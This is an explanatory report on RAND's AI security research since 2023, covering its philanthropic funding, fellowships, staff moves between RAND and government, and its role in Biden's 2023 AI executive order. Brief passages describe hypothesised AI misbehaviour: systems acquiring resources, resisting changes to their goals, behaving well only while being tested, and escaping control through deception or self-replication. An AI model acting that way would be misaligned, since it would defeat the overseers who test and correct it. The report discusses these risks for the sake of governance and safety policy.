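# RAND's frontier AI security research since 2023

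## What RAND is, and what AI safety researchers wanted governments to study

RAND is a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, that works mainly for the US government. Since 2023 it has built a research program on advanced AI that covers the theft of AI models, the use of AI in biological attacks, and what governments should do if machines come to match people at most intellectual work. Private gifts paid for much of that program. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale and how to prevent it, had been writing about several of these problems well before RAND began studying them.

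### How RAND chooses and pays for its work

The US Army Air Forces backed Project RAND, short for "research and development", from 1946, and RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It is known largely for its early work in computing and for helping US leaders develop theories of deterrence during the Cold War. By 2023 it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with its president.

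RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. Its steadiest clients come through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which US agencies pay outside organizations to run. RAND runs four: the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the Department of Homeland Security, the Arroyo Center for the Army, Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force, and the National Defense Research Institute for the Office of the Secretary of War, the Joint Staff, the Navy and several other defense bodies. These four produce only studies and analysis, though some other FFRDCs run laboratories or engineer weapons. RAND's staff research problems that the agencies bring them and report back, sometimes in classified form, but RAND publishes most of its work for free.

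RAND chooses the questions for its independently initiated research and funds the work from gifts and operating income, with no government client. It spends its philanthropic money on projects "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support". This matters for AI because agencies rarely commission studies of dangers they have not yet recognized, and gifts let RAND start before the agencies do.

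In *Philanthropically Supported Research*, RAND says that its findings rest on data and evidence and need not match donors' preferences. That assurance applies less well to its choice of topics, which RAND says is shaped partly by grantmakers' requests. RAND may have freely chosen a study that was also exactly what a donor wanted.

Before RAND publishes a research report, peer reviewers who had no part in the study criticize the draft. They can catch a weak method or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but they are much less likely to ask why RAND studied one danger and not another.

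### The centers that do the AI work

Most of RAND's AI security research is done in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which also studies biological threats, climate change and competition between major powers. The division's director, Matan Chorev, came to RAND from the State Department's policy planning staff. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he compares the division's task with RAND's work in its first years after the Second World War, when nobody was sure what nuclear weapons would mean for strategy and policymakers needed basic analysis before they could plan.

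The division started with two centers. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change global competition and the threats countries face. The Meselson Center worked to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. On 1 October 2025 RAND merged them into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Sella Nevo directs CAST. He previously led a Google team that used machine learning for humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting.

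RAND lists eight research areas for CAST. Several concern frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time of their development.

- AI security: protecting frontier AI systems, and assessing what AI can do in cyberattack and defense.
- AIxBio: risks and capabilities where AI meets biotechnology. This area includes Canary, a joint initiative with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.
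- Compute: how much computing power frontier AI needs, and how governments could use it as a policy instrument.
- Technology policy and governance: developing and criticizing specific legal and policy options.
- Bioresilience: detecting new pathogens early, containing outbreaks and physically protecting critical workers.
- Mirror biology: the prospect of organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might endanger all life on earth.
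- AI and energy: the electricity that AI requires.
- AI analysts: software that would carry out CAST's own research at machine speed.

CAST states that donors support much of this work and that much of it is independently initiated. A separate center in the same division, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI under Joel Predd, works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The division's published list of supporters includes Coefficient Giving, which made large gifts to RAND. This grantmaker was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

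### Jason Matheny

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on most of these subjects before he joined RAND. He holds a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. *Dr. Jason Matheny*, a profile from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists early posts at Oxford University, the World Bank, Princeton and the Center for Biosecurity, and two biotechnology companies he co-founded. He then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for US intelligence services. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and he became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

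Under President Biden, Jason Matheny coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, handled national security as a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and ranked as a deputy assistant to the president, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research. He became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), and still held the post in May 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him on a senior appointment. He was one of the few people who had worked both on biosecurity and at the top of US technology policy, and as RAND's head he could choose what a large research organization studied.

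### Two documents from before the program

Two documents show roughly what AI safety researchers wanted from governments before RAND's program began. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda in 2018. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a list of policy ideas in April 2023.

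*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) was written to orient researchers, so it consists mostly of questions. Dafoe separates AI safety, the technical problem of how people build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions around it. He names four sources of catastrophe: dictatorships that AI makes nearly impossible to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they care about to keep up. He wrote that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for advice, while scholars paid the subject almost no attention.

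Five years later Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, offered measures that a government could adopt. He presented them as his own opinions rather than his employer's, said none was original to him, and warned that further analysis might show that some would do net harm. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for immediate use, and he invited readers with relevant skills to help develop them. The list also reached readers outside AI safety circles when the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted it the same month as *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023).

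Dafoe and Muehlhauser were not independent of each other. Dafoe thanks Muehlhauser in his acknowledgments, and *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe 2018) lists Open Philanthropy among the funders of Dafoe's center. Muehlhauser also sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without shares or pay. The documents show the thinking of one connected group, which included Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that later gave RAND a lot of money. Other people who worked on AI safety had other priorities, but this is the right group to study for tracing how ideas reached RAND.

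### Five concerns

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it can do. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation, but copying the finished weights takes almost none, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Three of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas address this problem, though he never uses the word "weights". He wanted export controls on frontier models, strict cyber, physical and personnel security for them during and after training, and public funding for research on defensive information security. He also wanted some limits on access through an API, the interface customers use to send queries to a model on the developer's servers. Even without the weights, a customer could collect enough answers through an API to train a smaller model with similar performance.

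In 2018, when companies and universities still published most basic AI research, Dafoe asked whether they should stop. He reasoned that if a close race raises the risk of catastrophe, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading, and he asked at what point the state ought to step in. He barely discussed theft. Muehlhauser's version of the problem was much easier to hand to a security specialist because it included a model to guard and a requirement to guard it. In 2024 RAND published five security levels for guarding models.

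Muehlhauser's security rules depended on his proposals about compute, the computing power that goes into training. A government can't enforce rules on frontier models unless it knows who is developing them, so he proposed requiring a license to develop one. Developers could evade the license by training in secret, so he also proposed tracking the stocks and flows of advanced chips and licensing any large concentration of them. Security features on the chips could help verify compliance.

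He suggested using a compute threshold to decide which models the rules cover, so that they apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. His example was the compute that $1 billion could buy in 2023. He presented this as simpler than a threshold based on what a model can do, and it is, because officials can count chips and hours before anyone knows how the model behaves. But the threshold measures an input rather than what a model can do. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross it, and as training methods improve, models below it will be able to do what once took far more compute. Dafoe had already listed compute among five probable inputs to AI progress, with talent, data, insight and money, and had asked whether anyone could measure them sensibly.

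Rivalry between great powers is central to Dafoe's agenda. He defines a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead. If safety requires long caution before anyone deploys a powerful system, and the first to deploy wins a great deal, each competitor has a reason to be less careful than it would like to be, even if all of them understand the danger. He asks whether a narrow lead makes this worse, what might set off a race, and how states could end one. The institutions he considers range from an international agency that sets safety standards, through bodies that verify or enforce compliance, to an authority that would itself control the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in the 1940s. He was guardedly hopeful, partly because he considered relations between China and the West at the time relatively cooperative compared with earlier arms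 races, but there is much less reason for that hope now.

Safety researchers were already drawing on RAND's work. Dafoe, for example, cites a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn about how AI might affect the chance of nuclear war.

Muehlhauser discussed rivalry only in a footnote, where he wrote that he weakly expected subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research to do more harm than good, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. Defense agencies generally want the United States to stay ahead. A safety researcher who wants more time and an official who wants a larger lead can agree about guarding model weights and controlling chips, but they disagree about how fast the United States should go.

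Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Dafoe distinguishes accidents caused by a system being "too dumb" from those caused by it being "too clever" and finding a solution nobody intended. He worries more about the second kind in the long run. A system with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and to keep its goal from being changed, and a capable enough one might recognize a safety test and behave well until it ends. He doesn't claim to know how hard the problem is, and his scale runs from easy cases, where safety adds 1 to 10 percent to the cost of development, to cases where safety costs more than development itself. He also cites a survey in which most AI researchers thought superhuman AI was very likely to be beneficial, but most also gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

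Muehlhauser suggested that large computing clusters have a power cutoff with no connection to any network, since an attacker could interfere with remote shutdown. He believed that most data centers had nothing of the kind. He also wanted public funding for specific kinds of research on aligning AI with human intentions and understanding its inner workings, and he warned that loosely defined grants could advance AI's abilities faster than the means of controlling them. This concern is the hardest of the five to explain to a security agency, because the agency's methods mostly start from an enemy with intentions and resources, and here there may be no enemy.

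Neither document discusses biological misuse, which became one of RAND's main AI subjects. Dafoe mentions synthetic biology once, in a list of other technologies that might matter. Muehlhauser has no biology item. The closest is his call for strict safety testing of frontier models, with some evaluation by an independent auditor, but he doesn't specify which dangers the tests should look for. The concern probably reached RAND another way, since Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity as a separate area alongside AI risk and Matheny had worked in biosecurity himself.

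Researchers can measure the biological risk from AI by using red teams to estimate uplift. Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as the internet alone. A chatbot that recites facts about a pathogen gives little uplift if a library holds the same facts. A red team is a group of people who play the attacker to find out what a real attacker could do. Researchers can give several red teams the same attack to plan, let only some of them use an AI model, and have experts score all the plans without knowing which teams had it.

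## The Open Philanthropy gifts and the technology policy fellowships

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy began helping RAND fund and staff its red-team experiments and security studies. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended a gift of $5.5 million that month and also published his list of policy ideas. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the gift as he thought best, and he used part of it to start a training program in technology policy.

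### Eight gifts

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, usually funds them. Since 2023, the two organizations have announced eight gifts to RAND to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

| Award date | Amount | Use that Matheny chose | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund on emerging technology and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
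| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new center for China studies | Luke Muehlhauser |
| 2023 (probable) | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several emerging technology initiatives | — |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) | Trevor Levin |
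| August 2024 | $3.4 million | Forecasting platform, over two years | Benjamin Tereick |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |

Six of these gifts belong to Open Philanthropy's program on potential risks from advanced AI. They add up to $32 million, with $16 million in 2023, $13.5 million in 2024 and $2.5 million in 2025. The biosecurity and forecasting gifts bring the total to $49.4 million. Muehlhauser recommended at least $21 million of that total.

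The stated uses are broad. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the research fund as a way to give policymakers the information they need to make wise decisions about technology and security. By October the list had grown to include RAND's graduate school, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, and a research center on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Of Good Ventures' later announcements, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* returns to the original two uses, and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the longer list. None of these announcements divides the sum between the uses. Only Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* ties a whole AI gift to one part of RAND. It also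 describes the August 2024 award as following support given in July, which helps date the $5 million gift.

The largest gift came from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team, not its AI team. According to Good Ventures, it paid for policy and technical research on preventing and preparing for pandemics, and for training people to work in the field. That fits the earlier guess that the concern about biological misuse reached RAND independently.

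The forecasting gift paid for a platform where professional forecasters and RAND staff would make predictions to inform RAND's work, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*. Open Philanthropy had already given seed funding to INFER, a crowd-forecasting program for policymakers that the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs had run since 2022. INFER now belongs to RAND under a new name, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND Program Update*.

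Tax filings also record this money. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles them, lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million. Good Ventures entered all of them as "general support". They make up nearly four-fifths of the $50 million in grants that the filings record for RAND from all 39 funders between 2020 and 2024, a figure that excludes government contracts. One payment of $10 million in 2023 matches none of the AI gifts. It was probably the first part of the $14 million for biosecurity, which would place that gift in 2023. No single payment of $6 million appears for 2024, so the money for TASP may have come in parts or through another body.

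Open Philanthropy's $16 million in AI gifts from 2023 was less than 5 percent of RAND's annual revenue at the time. That revenue had reached $469.7 million by fiscal year 2025, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Charitable contributions from all donors made up $59.2 million of it, slightly more than the Department of Homeland Security paid and well above the Army's $47.1 million. The gifts mattered more to RAND's AI program, which was starting nearly from nothing, and a new center that gets $6 million in one month can hire a lot of people. The sums were also a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the funder's AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million, so that year's $2.5 million for RAND was less than 1 percent.

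RAND's list of supporters for 2025 also includes Longview, a philanthropic adviser that directs money to AI safety, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that RAND and METR share the roughly $38 million that the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative, raised for Canary.

### Money at the president's discretion

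Open Philanthropy normally pays for something specific. For example, it says it recommended $130,000 for ETH Zürich so that a named professor could develop a test of whether AI agents can break published defenses. By contrast, it describes its money for RAND as a gift "to be spent at the discretion of RAND president and CEO Jason Matheny."

An older grant to RAND is an example of an ordinary project grant. In 2014 Vermont's legislature required a report on legalizing marijuana but provided no money for it. State officials found $20,000, but Beau Kilmer, the RAND researcher who would lead the work, believed a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, the grantmaker knew who would write the report, what the law required it to cover, and that it was due by 15 January 2015.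 It expected that if it refused, Vermont would still get a report, but from cheaper and probably less experienced researchers. It also recorded its doubts, including that RAND's rates seemed fairly high.

A discretionary gift has no such plan to examine. RAND's president, Matheny, decides which centers, people and studies to spend the money on after he receives it. The donor doesn't commission a report, so it has no deadline to enforce and no draft to accept or reject. When an agency hires RAND, someone in government has at least decided that the question is worth asking, but with a gift Matheny makes that decision.

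Open Philanthropy's reasons were mostly about Matheny. In 2024 it said that it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, the intelligence research agency, at his Georgetown center, and in the White House, and that RAND was well placed to use the money. Open Philanthropy was betting on his judgment about which questions mattered, much of which it already shared.

Matheny seems to have had real discretion over the money. He put AI money into a graduate school and a center on China, which a grantmaker that cared only about AI risk would probably not have funded. Research on China can help with AI policy, since Dafoe and others worried about a race between great powers, but it can also produce findings unrelated to AI.

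Still, Open Philanthropy had influence without a contract. It gave RAND money for AI and related technology six times in about two years, and each gift after the first depended on its satisfaction with how things were going. Matheny would have known that if he spent the first $5.5 million on highway policy, the next $10.5 million would be much less likely. A donor that renews every few months doesn't need to specify a project, because the recipient can work out what sort of project will lead to another gift. But Matheny had worked on biosecurity and AI for years, so Open Philanthropy may simply have found someone who already wanted to do what it hoped RAND would do. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened or he chose subjects to please the donor.

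### What RAND tells readers about its donors

RAND acknowledges that donors support much of the research at CAST, the center that absorbed TASP. Readers have to consult RAND's list of funders to find out which donors.

That list names the grantmakers and donors whose support totaled at least $100,000 in the fiscal year. It separates unrestricted gifts, which RAND can use as it likes, from directed gifts, which are given for a specific purpose. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is listed under unrestricted gifts as "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". The trust holds charitable money for other donors and pays it out on their advice. The names Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy don't appear, so a reader who knows only those names could easily miss the connection.

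RAND gives no amount for any donor on the list and doesn't show which studies a gift supported. CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny founded, sorts donors into bands in its *Funding Policy*, such as $200,000 to $499,999, so readers can tell major supporters from minor ones. The public knows the size of the gifts to RAND because Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures chose to publish the amounts.

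Open Philanthropy's support for RAND matters more for AI than for most of RAND's subjects. Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy officer, had publicly proposed a threshold based on computing power, along with licenses and strict security for frontier models. A RAND report that supports a similar measure may be entirely right, and its evidence should count the same whoever paid. But a congressional staffer who treats the report as a second, independent opinion overestimates its independence, and would want to know that Open Philanthropy also supports RAND.

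### The fellowships

The training program that Matheny set up with the first gift became the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. RAND invited applications from anyone between undergraduate and mid-career level, according to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a notice on the opportunities board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Fellows did in-depth independent research on technology and security policy, with mentoring from RAND's policy experts. They could also spend an average of up to a day a week on work for RAND's clients. Fellowships normally lasted one year at first and could be extended for two more. Fellows could work full-time or part-time, at a RAND office or from home.

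RAND later changed the terms. In a newer version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, fellowships usually last six months and can be renewed for up to three years in total, and fellows work on TASP's own research areas. Fellows in the United States receive stipends of $40,000 to $200,000 and support for health insurance, while pay in the United Kingdom depends on experience. The board labels this version as AI-generated, so the figures may contain errors.

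Applicants also had to be able to get and keep a government security clearance. That limited the program to US and UK citizens and people who had lived in Britain for at least a year, which shut out many of the foreign researchers on whom AI research depends heavily. The requirement suited RAND, whose main clients are defense and security agencies, and meant those agencies could more easily hire fellows later.

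RAND already had a model for the technology fellowship in its *Stanton Fellows* program in nuclear security, which gives researchers a year of independent study and the same allowance of one day a week for client work. Doctoral students get $75,000, postdoctoral researchers $110,000 and junior faculty $137,000, and RAND expects all of them to produce studies relevant to policy. The technology fellowship was open to a much wider range of people, including undergraduates, and its pay varied more. Nuclear security fellows would normally come from university departments that had taught the subject for decades, but in 2023 very few universities had anything similar for frontier AI.

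The four gifts that name the training program total $21 million. If a quarter of that went to stipends, it would pay for more than forty years of fellows' time at $120,000 a year, the middle of the stipend range, before insurance and office costs. The real number could be far lower or higher, since Open Philanthropy did not publish how Matheny split the money.

Jeffrey Lee, a former fellow, is a molecular biologist who now designs tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, according to RAND's *Jeffrey Lee*. His case shows that the fellowship could lead to a job at RAND. By 2025 RAND was also advertising fixed-term jobs similar to fellowships. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate* offered a one-year appointment, renewable for up to two more years, at $47,100 to $156,500. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* offered up to three years at $115,400 to $246,600. For both, RAND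 preferred applicants who could get a US clearance but did not require it, a looser rule than the fellowship's.

The fellowship is easy to confuse with the placements made by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that has also received money from Open Philanthropy. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had earlier run a similar program. It reported that the program's first class had 15 fellows who worked on AI or biosecurity policy, one of whom joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security through a think tank track.

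RAND's and Horizon's fellowships differ mainly in who the fellow works for. RAND chose and paid its own fellows and supervised their research, and they worked at RAND unless they left for another job. Horizon places its fellows at outside organizations, where they take direction from the host's staff while Horizon supports the placement. A think tank such as RAND can be a host, and a Horizon fellow there would work beside RAND's own fellows but would have been selected separately. Open Philanthropy's money could thus reach the same office through both programs. The programs are still separate, and a RAND fellowship was not in itself a government placement.

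### Moves between RAND and government

Senior officials have moved from government to RAND, including Matheny from the White House and Matan Chorev from the State Department. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, worked on biodefense policy in the White House and then led strategic partnerships at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Biden and Trump, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Steph Guerra*. She later led a RAND study on biosecurity strategy, and RAND's *Staff* now lists her among CAST's leaders.

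Some of this is normal after a party loses an election. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, looked at 35 people who had worked on AI policy for Biden and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined AI companies. Washington think tanks have long employed officials from the last administration, some of whom return to government with the next one. Guerra's case differs somewhat because she also served under Trump.

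The best evidence for moves in the other direction is RAND's own recruiting. In *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Associate*, a job advertisement for TASP, RAND wrote that its alumni had taken important roles at the National Security Council, the Commerce and Defense departments, and Congress. It also listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. RAND had good reason to mention the most impressive destinations in an advertisement. The advertisement names no people, gives no numbers and doesn't separate fellows from other former staff, so it is decent evidence that some people made these moves but almost none about how many did or what they worked on.

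The argument for encouraging such moves starts from a shortage of people who understand both how frontier models work and how federal agencies make rules. AI companies are competing for the same people. An agency writing a security standard for model weights needs someone who can tell which requirements are practical. Without one, it will probably ask the companies, which have an interest in the answer. A fellowship lets a biologist or an engineer learn policy for a year or more without first getting a government job, and the day a week on client work shows them what agencies need. Former officials who have dealt with AI companies on the government's behalf know which recommendations an agency could carry out.

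The argument against this arrangement concerns who decides what counts as expertise. Suppose a donor thinks that catastrophic risk from frontier models is the most important problem in AI policy and pays a think tank to train people. The training concentrates on that problem, and most applicants already find it important. Some then join agencies, and when an agency wants advice, its new staff know RAND's work and are likely to commission more of it. After several years the agency, the think tank and the donor all agree, which looks to an outsider like three separate judgments, though no one has had to lie or take instructions. People who would put other problems first, such as discrimination by automated systems or the market power of AI companies, have fewer fellowships to apply for. Senator Ted Cruz raised RAND's links with its donors in a 2024 letter.

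One reasonable reply is that the agencies do their own hiring, and a former fellow answers to superiors, lawyers and elected officials who don't share the donor's priorities. Another is that every fellowship has a funder. The Stanton Foundation supports RAND's work, and a fellowship named after it trains people in nuclear security on terms similar to those of the technology program. Ending philanthropic gifts also wouldn't leave the field neutral. CSET's donor list includes Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, although in its lower bands, and companies like these would be among the most likely to fund technology policy research if foundations stopped.

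The Stanton comparison is limited, however. In AI policy, Open Philanthropy paid for RAND's fellowships and gave $6 million to the center where fellows worked. It also paid for a forecasting platform and ran a fellowship that placed people in agencies and Congress. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board when he recommended the first gift, and RAND later studied how companies like Anthropic should protect their models. That is a lot of influence for one grantmaker in a small field, even if each gift was sensible on its own.

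Measuring the fellowships' effect on government would require knowing who the fellows were, which offices they joined, and what those offices later decided, and nobody has published these facts together. With that information, a critic could check whether offices that hired former fellows adopted RAND's recommendations more often than similar offices that hired none. Even that comparison would be flawed, since offices already worried about AI risk are more likely to hire such people. The grant announcements show that a donor with strong views on AI risk paid to train people at RAND, and RAND's advertisement makes it likely that some of them reached government, but neither shows that anyone made a different decision as a result.

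Long before it funded AI work at RAND, Open Philanthropy wrote that one of its reservations about its 2014 marijuana grant was that it might be unwise to concentrate its first criminal justice grants in "a small, close-knit researcher community." It went ahead partly because the grant was small, about one three-hundredth the size of its later AI gifts to RAND.

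## RAND's part in the October 2023 executive order on AI

Six months after Open Philanthropy's first AI gift, RAND researchers were helping the White House with a presidential order on AI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It covers workers' rights, privacy, civil rights, competition and the government's own use of AI, among other things. The dispute about RAND concerns section 4, on safety and security.

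### What companies had to report

An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't create new powers over private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make demands on industry for national defense. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to.

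The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

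Companies had to report three things about such models:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cyber measures that protected them;
- the results of red-team tests.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes federal technical standards, to write guidance on red-team tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

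The order also set compute thresholds, which Commerce could later replace. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order does not explain the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and the higher threshold would probably have missed all of them.

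Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The requirement applied to clusters whose machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days and 10^23 in less than 17 minutes. Real training runs are slower because no cluster achieves its theoretical maximum.

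### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who directed TASP, testified to a Senate homeland security subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. He had managed research programs at IARPA, as Matheny had, and then worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations. He noted that the opinions were his own, not RAND's, but that they built on earlier testimony by Matheny.

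In a letter dated 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Matheny that the order "captures all six" of them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cites only the testimony and the order for this claim, so anyone can check it by comparing the two.

Alstott wanted the government to require owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips to report to the government, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. The order required the reports but not the cybersecurity. On identity checks, it told Commerce to propose rules for American cloud providers that covered only foreign customers. The order's threshold was also higher, at 10^20 operations per second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do very roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training,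 so the threshold was equivalent to something like 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure.

Alstott wanted to require developers of frontier models to maintain responsible security during and after training, so that nobody could steal or leak the models. He suggested applying this requirement above 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier model had used. The order used the same threshold, but on security, section 4.2 only required companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights. A company that truthfully reported poor protection would have complied, though officials would have learned of the problem, which they had no regular way of doing before.

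Alstott's third and most demanding recommendation was that independent assessors would examine a frontier model before, during and after training, and the government could hold back an unsafe one. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. At the hearing, he told Senator Maggie Hassan that officials could give each model "a green light or a red light", according to the official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Section 4.2 of the executive order, however, gave the government no power to stop a release, and companies reported the results of their own tests.

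Alstott proposed a safe harbor that would let companies and agencies tell each other about safety and security failures without being penalized. Sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the order, which deal with testing, reporting, critical infrastructure and weapons, contain nothing like this. The nearest thing is an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, made up of experts from industry, academia and government. Reports under section 4.2 go only from companies to the government.

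Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. Alstott wanted to require sellers of both the DNA and the machines to check who their customers were. The order instead told the White House science office to write a framework that would "encourage" DNA providers to screen customers and orders. Federal agencies would then fund life-science research only if the researchers bought from providers that followed the framework. Privately funded buyers could still use other providers.

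Alstott also wanted every ordered DNA sequence above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, to be checked for its potential to cause disease. He asked for a universal screening system that would be kept up to date. The order followed his proposals most closely on screening. It called for a continuing process to identify dangerous sequences, technical standards from NIST, good security for the databases, and yearly stress tests by Homeland Security. But it set no minimum length and, as with customer checks, made screening compulsory only through research grants.

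Cruz was mostly right about which subjects the order covered, but wrong about the measures it adopted. The order dealt in some way with five of Alstott's six subjects, but it didn't adopt any of his proposals unchanged. He generally wanted the government to require safety measures, but the order mostly required information about them.

The shared figure of 10^26 is the best textual evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show who got the idea from whom. Alstott may have brought it to the White House, or he may have known it from a draft of the order when he testified. He and the White House could also both have taken it from wider discussion, since Muehlhauser had proposed a compute threshold in April. In his spoken testimony, Alstott left out the number and described the models only as several times larger than any existing one.

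### What RAND said about its help

According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. The letter cites a RAND spokesperson who described this help as initial recommendations for some of the provisions, but it also cites a December 2023 Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

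Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, presented RAND's part in the order as ordinary work. He said RAND exists to research important subjects and share the results with policymakers, a statement also reported in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). In 2025 a spokesperson told a reporter that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*.

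These accounts may all be true. An official who needs to define a large computing cluster might ask an expert for a recommendation, and the most useful recommendation is a paragraph the official can paste into a draft. RAND would call this technical expertise, and a reporter would call it drafting. The accounts differ on how much text RAND supplied, and only the drafts could settle that. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, name everyone who had worked on the order, and list relevant meetings. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports five requests in all. Cruz set a deadline of 27 September 2024, but as a member of the minority party he could not compel an answer on his own.

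The White House had good reason to ask outsiders. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had worked on AI at the Defense Department, told senators at Alstott's hearing that government had "a dramatic shortage of AI talent" when he and Alstott left. Senator Mitt Romney said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations and doubted that senators could write such a bill themselves. In the fall of 2023, few people outside the AI companies could write a workable paragraph about compute thresholds, and Alstott had recently worked in the same White House offices.

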